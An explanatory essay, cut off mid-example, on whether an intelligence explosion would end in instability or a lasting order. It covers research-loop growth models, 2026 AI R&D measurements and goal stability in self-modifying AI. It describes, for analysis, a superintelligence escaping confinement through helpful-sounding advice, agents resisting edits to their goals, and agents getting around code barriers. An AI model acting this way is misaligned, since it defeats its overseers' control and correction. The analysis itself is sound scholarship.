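# Would an intelligence explosion lead to lasting instability or to a stable order?

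## What an intelligence explosion is, and what could be stable or unstable after it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating without more human effort. Most writing on the idea is about whether it will happen, how fast it would go and whether people would survive it. A smaller literature is about what kind of world would follow. One answer is that change would continue indefinitely, with new technologies, governments and moral beliefs replacing old ones faster than anyone could plan for. The opposite answer is that somebody would use the new technology to build an order that sustains itself for millions of years. A good part of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "stable".

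The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

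The argument gives good reason to expect a next machine, but not to expect each step to come faster than the one before. That depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Good also expected such a machine too soon. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times one economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He also wrote of the later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

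Writers now use separate terms for the parts of Good's argument. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all human tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people. This is roughly human level, well short of Good's machine. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback process that leads from AGI to that machine, in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which does the same. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended, and it includes what Good meant by "docile". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, wrote that nobody yet had a solution to it. They also pointed out that if people went on building more numerous and more capable systems without solving alignment, the likely alternative to a lasting human order would be a world ruled by misaligned AI. The question of whether the order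 would last applies to that world too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate, they compress the years 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this compressed history, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human thinking would not speed up to match the technology, so the effect would be more like a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

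The same two writers add that feedback loops cannot accelerate forever, so this one will eventually level off. The explosion would therefore be temporary, which leaves open what happens afterward.

### Whether anyone can see past it

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that nobody could answer that question in advance. He expected AI of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He reasoned that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals, and at that point "our models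 must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers had felt this first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable quite soon.

Vinge thought Good had left out the worst consequences. He argued that the machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought confining it would not work for long, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would have plenty of time to devise advice that sounds helpful but lets it escape.

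Vinge's wall is a limit on what we can foresee from before an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't imply lasting instability afterward. An outcome can be impossible to foresee and still never change once it arrives. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot. The comparison shows only that unpredictability and eventual stability are compatible. A roulette ball settles because friction drains its energy, and anyone who expects history to settle has to name what would have a similar effect.

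Vinge did not treat the world after an intelligence explosion as entirely unforeseeable. He compared the event to an avalanche and wrote that people still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". That advice is useful only if some choices made before the event have foreseeable effects after it. Vinge associated a settled world with the failure of AI. In that case, computer hardware would stop improving, and the result would be a golden age and also the end of progress. Many later writers who take a lasting order seriously instead expect it to come from AI that works.

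### Technology, power and values

At least three things could change or settle after an intelligence explosion: the technology people have, who holds power, and the values that guide whoever holds it. Specifying which of these is supposed to be stable clears up much of the confusion. They affect each other, but none simply follows from the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought paper, uses a slightly different list, with values, institutions and distributions of resources as separate things that might become fixed this century.

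Suppose one government gains control of every army and police force in the world, staffs them with AI systems loyal to it, and otherwise leaves people alone. Industries appear and vanish within months, and nobody can predict what people will be making, eating or arguing about in ten years, though it is clear who will be in charge. The distribution of power in this world is perfectly stable even though its technology is extremely unstable. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point in general terms when they write that a period of enormous change could let regimes entrench themselves and then last an extremely long time.

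Technology could also stop changing while power remains unstable. Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which essentially all important technologies have been invented. Reaching it would remove one major cause of upheaval, since no new weapon or medium would upset the existing balance, but armies could still fight with the weapons they had.

Values are harder to identify than rulers, but Forethought considers them much more important. It treats any procedure by which a person's values might change on reflection as part of those values. Power could change hands a hundred times while every successor wanted roughly the same things. Values could also change while the ruler stayed the same. Vinge argued that a mind that stayed at the same capacity for thousands of years would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop". To live on as a person it would have to grow, and once it had grown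 enough, it might feel little kinship with what it had been. On this view, a ruler who never died could hold power forever and still end up with aims the original would have rejected. This is usually called value drift, a change in the goals of a person, AI system or institution that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Good came close to the problem in 1965, when he discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead gradually improve itself "out of all recognition", but he did not discuss whether its aims would still be recognisable.

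### What "stable" and "locked in" mean

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose definitions are the most careful in this literature, call an institution, or any other feature of the world, very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They mean the probability assigned by an imagined observer who knows far more than anyone alive and has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still has to treat things like the weather, or the exact DNA of people not yet born, as chance. A person today who says "this institution is 50% likely to be very stable" therefore means that there are even odds that this observer would consider it very likely to last.

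Under their definition, something can be stable against some causes of change and not others. For example, a constitution might withstand invasion, rebellion and the death of everyone who wrote it, but still be changed by a popular vote. They think this mixed kind of stability is plausibly the good kind, where change can happen only through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection.

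Lock-in is an event that greatly narrows how some important feature of the world could plausibly turn out in the long run. Global value lock-in is the special case in which powerful actors might still adopt many different values before the event, but afterwards hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to leave it. For practical purposes, a case counts as lock-in if it lasts millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is, even if something like an encounter with aliens ends it after a billion years.

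Under the more natural definition, something is locked in when nobody can change it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) comes close to this in *The precipice*, describing lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the wording because "impossible" always means impossible for somebody, and it is often unclear who that is or what options they have. Suppose an AI system controls every weapon on Earth, and its designers built it to want one constitution kept forever. It has the power to change the constitution but will never want to. If lock-in requires that nobody can make a change, this world might not be locked in, which seems wrong. Forethought makes the same objection, and thinks that rulers who could alter their society but won't are among the central cases the word should cover.

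Ord chose his wording because his subject is existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and potential is a matter of what people could still do. Whether the world will settle depends more on what people will do, so the definition by uncertainty fits that question better. Its inventors admit that this definition puts a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess in the same class as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. The definition also has no sharp boundary, since nobody can say how much uncertainty has to disappear.

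Under this definition, lock-in need not produce order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe many independent groups sending waves of space colonists in different directions, so that nobody could ever again coordinate them all. That would rule out a vast number of futures, but the groups could still quarrel forever. Forethought mentions a society locked into cycles of boom and bust, where every decade differs from the last but the range of possible events never widens.

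### Five long-run futures

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use these terms to set out five claims about what will become of intelligent life over millions or trillions of years. The claims differ in what happens and in when the outcome becomes fixed.

| Future | What happens | When the outcome is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Already |
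| Evolution towards reproductive fitness | Intelligent life spreads through the stars, and competition favours whatever reproduces best | Already |
| Moral convergence | Reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Already |
| Permanent unpredictability | At no time can anyone foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years | Never |
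| Many possible stable outcomes | People can make many features of society last for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms | Not yet, perhaps soon |

They defend the last one, claiming that AGI would make lasting institutions technically feasible, with a wide choice of goals, so that early events could decide what happens for the rest of time. This claim concerns feasibility. A world in which people could build a permanent order might still go extinct, evolve towards fitness, or converge on one morality, and the three writers grant that one could reasonably argue that any of these is the probable outcome. They also allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution that its own founders could not later change.

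They think permanent unpredictability is the unlikely outcome, mainly because of simple arithmetic. If a civilisation has some fixed chance each year of entering a lasting order, and can never leave it, then over a long enough time it is nearly certain to enter one. With a chance of one in ten thousand a year, the odds of staying out for 100,000 years are about one in 22,000.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the yearly chance of a lasting order is fixed. That chance might shrink as power spreads across more planets and more rivals, and if it shrank fast enough, the world could stay unsettled forever. They reply that if lasting orders became permanently unlikely, that would be a sign that some feature of the world had stabilised. This is true, but most people would call a galaxy lastingly unstable if its only permanent fact were that nobody could ever impose a permanent order.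 The arithmetic makes it hard to believe that nothing will ever settle, but it doesn't show that the things people care about will.

### One power or several

The debate also relies on a distinction between a singleton and a multipolar world, in which several independent powers continue to compete or bargain. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation. The term is deliberately broad and could cover a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that keeps the peace and is otherwise almost undetectable. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone followed it and favoured others who did. A world government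 on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. But whether the world is a singleton or multipolar doesn't determine whether it is stable. A singleton can contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may vote to change its policy every year. In a multipolar world, rivals can stay in a stalemate for a very long time under defence dominance, which means that holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them.

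### Seven cases

General arguments don't go much further than this, because so much depends on the mechanism. Seven cases have arguments detailed enough to check step by step. Two are about drivers of change, a research loop that speeds itself up and an AI that rewrites itself. Two are attempts at order from a single centre, through a constitution enforced by AI or a state or company that makes its lead permanent. Two involve many rivals side by side, in an economy of competing digital minds or in the settlement of other star systems. The last is whether markets and democracy, which already exist, could survive into the far future.

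Arguments for a stable order tend to be more detailed than arguments for instability, because only a stable order needs a mechanism to maintain it. Counting the arguments on each side would therefore prove little. It is more useful to ask of each argument which of technology, power and values would keep changing, which would settle, what would keep the settled ones from changing again, and how that might fail.

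## A research loop that speeds itself up: how long can rapid change last?

Whether a research loop speeds up or fades depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to research effort, but each discovery leaves harder problems to solve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an equation for this that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, when nearly all research effort was still human.

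Call the level of AI capability A. More exactly, A stands for the efficiency of the algorithms, so if A doubles, it takes half as much computing to reach a given level of performance. The rate of discovery is then

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

where Ȧ is how much A rises per unit of time and L is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much more effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the discoveries, and at lower values researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises.

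With human researchers, L grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in step with A. Putting A in place of L and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = k · A^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant. If λ is larger than β, every gain in capability raises the growth rate. If they are equal, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls but never reaches zero.

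Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With λ−β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so they take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. With λ−β = −0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

| λ−β | Time for each doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time to a trillionfold gain (40 doublings) |
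|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times the last | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 0 | Always 12 months | 10 years | 40 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times the last | 75 years | 2.5 million years |

In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinite capability at month 41 (a finite-time singularity). Nothing physical becomes infinite, so one of the equation's assumptions has to fail before then. It would probably fail early, since the twentieth doubling would take about half a day, which is too short to train and test a new frontier model. The date is also very sensitive to the exponents. With λ−β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the doublings take about 15 years in total.

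### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for progress that literally goes to infinity. They mostly study a weaker condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more people or chips. Other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, don't show it, and even steady progress there has required ever more researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration in AI would therefore have to be driven by AI itself.

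Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link in this loop is the percentage rise in its output when its input rises by 1%. Over the long run, the link from effort to algorithms has strength λ/β. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three strengths exceeds 1. The simple model assumes that effort grows in proportion to A, so the strengths of the other two links multiply to 1, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

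Cunningham and colleagues then tried to estimate the strength of each link. They set the link from effort to algorithms at 1, because both appeared to be tripling every year. For the link from algorithms to capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They had almost no data on how much capability adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add for the loop to speed itself up. Each extra point on the index would need to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive models from Anthropic.

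Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, after about 16 points of progress since early 2025. The actual gain therefore seems to have been about 9% per point, compounded. On these numbers, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, below the 1 it needs.

This estimate is shaky and could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. They also think the effect of each point has been growing, so an average over 16 points understates the effect of the latest ones. The first link matters just as much. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the requirement falls to about 7% a point, which the loop already exceeds. The calculation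 is useful for deciding what laboratories should measure, but we can't yet use it to determine whether they meet the requirement.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrived at a closely related threshold by asking whether a small improvement grows or dies away from one development cycle to the next, much as an epidemiologist asks how many new infections each case causes. The answer depends on a reproduction number:

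R = χa/σ

The gain a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is the part of this gain that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. When R is above 1, improvements amplify. If the whole gain reaches the next model (χ = 1), a and σ correspond to λ and β, so R > 1 is the same condition as before.

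The formula doesn't include the speed of research. A company that doubles its research budget will make faster progress, but in the basic model R doesn't change. Progress can therefore be very fast with R below 1, and a loop that has only just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. Burtsev also shows that several laboratories, each with R below 1, can form a network with R above 1 if they pick up each other's improvements quickly enough, so measurements from a single company could miss that the network has passed 1.

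The delay before an improvement produces a better successor also limits growth. If that delay is τ years, the improvement's effect cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ per year, however much research people pay for. With R = 2 and a half-year delay, the effect can double at most once every six months. Capability could still rise very fast, but any fixed delay rules out a finite-time singularity, in which capability would become infinite on a particular date.

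Burtsev's simulations also include a ceiling on what current research methods can reach. Without feedback, AI reaches human level after 24 years and a chosen level of superintelligence after 96. With the strongest feedback simulated, it reaches human level after 4.5 years and that level of superintelligence less than six months later. But σ rises without limit near the ceiling, so R falls back below 1 and the acceleration ends. A breakthrough that raised the ceiling could start another period of acceleration. The ceiling and the dates are assumptions, so these results are not a forecast, but they show that a burst of very rapid progress can soon be followed by a slowdown.

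### What the laboratories measured in 2026

By autumn 2026 there were measurements of the loop itself, the most dramatic of which counted activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks and people still set the priorities.

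The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

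The amount of code grew roughly eightfold, self-reported productivity rose fourfold, and the pace of progress about doubled. These figures cover different periods and measure different things, so dividing one by another would be misleading. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from Burtsev's χ, with much of the potential gain lost somewhere between writing code and having a better model.

The doubling is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR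 found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That may be right, but a doubling of speed doesn't establish it, because a loop too weak to sustain itself would also roughly double the speed of progress. In the loop of strength 0.56 from the earlier estimate, each 1% gain in algorithms leads to a further gain of 0.56%, which leads to another of about 0.31%, and so on. These gains add up to about 2.3 times what people and hardware would have produced alone, and the pace then levels off. To tell such a loop from a self-sustaining one, researchers would have to see whether the speed kept rising while staff and computing stayed fixed, but in 2026 the laboratories were expanding both.

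Which kinds of work AI speeds up also matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Work that requires judgement is harder still. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

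If that unevenness lasts, algorithmic progress could accelerate without much effect on the rest of the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could produce far more mathematics and software while medicine or diplomacy moved at close to its old pace. Narrow progress might also spill over, for instance if a system built to optimise benchmarks found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. Most of the protection that unevenness seems to offer would then disappear.

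### Why acceleration has to end

The loop could run into other limits long before it reaches physical ones. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process still needs as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that an AI agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, in which case the loop isn't really closed.

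Hardware improves more slowly than software. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing as human-level AI, and the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If there were only just enough computing for human-level AI when it arrived, the chips and power stations for superintelligence would take about 18 more years to build, however good the algorithms were. AI could shorten that time by earning money to buy more computing, or by designing and running factories. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in a fuller model, where the added feedback can push a weak research loop over the threshold, though they expect the economic loops to run more slowly. Voters and governments can also slow construction. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

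People may find ways around each of these obstacles, but not around physical limits. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrated those limits in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, which is quite ordinary growth, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. If the economy doubled every year instead, it would reach that size in about 234 years.

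Physical limits apply more clearly to AI capability than to economic output. Output measures value, not mass, and a film is worth far more than the device that stores it, so perhaps a fixed number of atoms could hold ever more value. It's hard to say exactly when value per atom must stop rising. But AI capability depends on physical operations, each of which takes energy and time. Efficiency can still improve a lot, because today's chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information, and future chips may avoid erasing most bits. Even then, quantum mechanics limits how many operations per second a given amount of energy can support.

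Energy is limited too. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, a difference of about 44 doublings. Our energy use would reach the Sun's full output in about 1,500 years if it grew 2% a year, and in 44 years if it doubled every year. The next large source of energy is another star. If a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. After a thousand years, that volume would be growing at only 0.3% a year.

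Acceleration therefore has to end, and so does exponential growth in the use of matter and energy. If the loop is strong, that growth might use up most of what is available near the Sun within decades.

### Whether discoveries run out

Change could continue after acceleration ends. To conclude that change also ends, one needs the further claim that discoveries run out at technological maturity. The argument for this claim is that the laws of physics are fixed and limit how well any device can do its job. For example, no engine can exceed a certain efficiency, and no signal can travel faster than light. Once the best possible devices, or close to them, are in use, nothing important is left to invent. A fast enough research loop might reach that point within a few generations or even a few years.

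Novelty will never literally run out. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list will settle every question of arithmetic, so mathematics will never be finished. No one could try every possible design, either. A small protein made of 100 units, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10^130 possible sequences, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

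Maturity, however, requires only that people come close to the best achievable performance, which they can do without trying everything. There are countless possible bridges, but if a builder already has one that is 99% as good as physics permits, finding a better one won't destabilize the world. People could keep discovering new theorems, proteins and songs forever, even if no new discovery made much practical difference.

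Competition is a more serious problem for the argument. The best way to attack a computer network depends on how the defender has set it up, and the defender will change the setup after the attack. Military tactics, advertising and political campaigns may also have no best method, because success depends on doing what rivals don't expect. In these areas, useful new tactics might never run out, even if every machine had reached its physical limit. That doesn't necessarily lead to upheaval. Two perfect players of rock-paper-scissors will surprise each other forever and still win equally often. Whether new tactics shift power depends on how much one side can gain from a surprise.

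Maturity might also lie so far off that change is permanent for practical purposes. In the bottom row of the table, where λ−β is −0.5, a trillionfold improvement takes 2.5 million years, longer than our species has existed. But after 10,000 years, capability would be growing at only about 0.02% a year, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. In this model, any loop weak enough to last for millions of years stops producing constant upheaval quite early on. Sustaining the upheaval would take a stronger loop, which would approach the limits quickly.

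There are two ways out of this trade-off. First, Burtsev's ceiling could keep rising if new scientific ideas opened up new areas of research as old ones were exhausted. For change to stay rapid, though, the new areas would have to keep arriving on time and keep getting bigger, which seems unlikely in a universe with fixed laws. The second way seems more plausible. Average progress could fall almost to nothing, and then one late discovery, perhaps a weapon that defeats every known defence, could overturn an order that had lasted 100,000 years. A civilisation would find it very hard to know that no such discovery remained. A thousand years without an important discovery would be good evidence, but not proof, that it was near maturity.

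Rapid technological change therefore seems unlikely to continue forever. Long quiet periods with occasional shocks are harder to rule out, and how much those shocks matter depends on whether anyone can stop or absorb them.

### Politics after the acceleration

Even if technology settles, governments and moral beliefs may keep changing. For most of recorded history technology changed very slowly by modern standards, yet dynasties fell, empires broke up, and Christianity and Islam each spread across several continents. Mature technology might provide surveillance and automated force that those rulers lacked. But then the stability would come from somebody using those tools to stay in power, and they might not want to, or might fail.

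Any institution that survives the acceleration will also have made its most important decisions in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of how little institutions speed up under pressure. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it had to give at least 15 days' notice. In the 41-month example, the tenth doubling of AI capability would take about as long as that notice period. Cunningham and colleagues warn that elites could capture institutions that fall behind. A small lead can also grow quickly while progress is accelerating, so the acceleration might end with one power in charge of everything or with several still fighting.

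There is even less reason to expect moral beliefs to stop changing when invention stops. People who can build almost anything still have to decide what is worth building and who should have it, and competition may go on favouring some values over others long after the last important invention. If AI systems did most of the research, the outcome would also depend heavily on whether their aims stayed the same through repeated redesign.

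## An AI that rewrites itself: would its goals survive?

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro asked whether AI systems that improve themselves would still behave as their makers intended "even after many generations of self-improvement". If they would, an AI in charge of a government or an army could keep the same values for as long as it ran; otherwise, its values could drift even if its hold on power was secure.

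### Why an agent would guard its goals

Omohundro's answer treats an agent simply as any system that takes whichever actions it expects to serve its goal best. A self-modifying agent can edit its own software, and as Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), such an edit affects everything the agent does from then on. The agent therefore has reason to look for better algorithms, since their benefits last forever. An edit that slightly alters its goal also has permanent effects, but they are bad by the standard of its present goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to preserve books, and an arsonist offers it an edit that would make it want to burn them. The edited agent would be satisfied with the result, but the agent makes the decision with its old goal and turns the edit down because it predicts fewer books.

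This reasoning works for almost any goal and doesn't assume that the agent fears change, but it has exceptions. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted, and it gives three cases in which an agent would want to change its goal. Two are minor: the goal might refer to the agent's own stored goal, or it might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflict. An agent can make its threats credible by giving itself a real desire for revenge and showing rivals the edited code. Agents that can inspect each other therefore have a reason to change their goals to bargain better, and a desire adopted for one conflict might outlast it.

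All this shows only that an agent would try to keep its goals. To succeed, it must predict what goals the edited version will have. Omohundro expected agents to study themselves and write out their goals as a utility function, a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. If an agent stored that function in a separate file, it could rewrite everything else, copy the file into the new version and keep backups. Today's language models have no such file. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights together, and any goals a model has are stored in the same weights as its knowledge and skills. An edit meant to improve its mathematics might also shift its goals, and nobody can yet reliably detect such a shift by examining the weights. Greater intelligence helps the agent predict its successor, but the successor will also be more intelligent and therefore harder to predict.

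### The Löbian obstacle

One response is to demand proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a faster successor that has the same goal, the same axioms and the same rule about acting. This ought to be the easiest case of all. The agent can't work out beforehand everything the successor will do, since a successor that it could predict so fully would add little. It has to reason in general terms:

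1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If these axioms prove that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step, even though it looks harmless. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Call the axioms and rules T. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. So if T proved, for every action, "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe", T would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

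Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then P".

- Suppose T proves S. T can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves S. Combined with S itself, this gives P. So if T proves S, then T proves P, and T can establish this about itself.
- Now add the assumption that T vouches for P, meaning that it proves "if T proves P, then P". T can join the two results to get "if T proves S, then P".
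- That is exactly S. So T has proved S, and by the first step it proves P.

When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's theorem that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The successor in the example may be perfectly safe, but its predecessor cannot prove this by this general route. It could still prove particular facts about the successor's program, such as that it never alters a certain file. It could also prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. An agent that refused both options would never improve, so its goals would stay the same.

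Later work offers several solutions, each with a drawback. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests barring the successor from acting and using it only to find proofs, which the original agent would judge. For an AI that edits itself, the equivalent is to put part of its code off limits. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would hold, because an agent that stood to gain from a forbidden edit could build a separate program to do the same job.

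*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Its agents can believe something without believing that they know it, which is enough to block the derivation of Löb's theorem. This removes the paradox, but an agent that admits it may be wrong about its successor still has to decide how much risk to accept.

The most developed approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Early results relied on an imaginary kind of computer that could look ahead to the output of any program, including its own. *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, considers such a computer infeasible in our universe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to do without it. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, meaning they choose whatever they would have wanted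 to commit to in advance. Such an agent would already carry out a threat worth making, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself to desire revenge.

Their strongest theorem covers an agent that doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by the same rule. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent never judges an edit to itself strictly better than no edit. The theorem assumes that each edit can change only one future response, and that the agent knows how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches. The theorem doesn't rule out edits that the agent judges neutral or changes made by mistake. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, another post on this theory, argues that an updateless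 agent would probably prefer a successor with a different decision rule.

The Löbian obstacle undermines the hope that a sufficiently logical machine could guarantee that its goals would never change. It doesn't prevent self-improvement in practice, because no laboratory builds AI systems that wait for a proof of safety before they act.

### When the goal's own concepts disappear

An agent that copied its goal perfectly could still lose it if its ontology changed. An ontology is an agent's inventory of what the world contains, and a goal has to refer to things in that inventory. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, the new ontology may have no clearly defined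 atoms. The goal would then be unchanged in memory, but the agent could no longer use it to rank states of the world.

De Blanc worked through a case small enough to calculate. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal gives a value of 1 to position four, the right end, and 0 to the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. Should it stand at the new right end, or at the fourth position, which is now one step short of the end?

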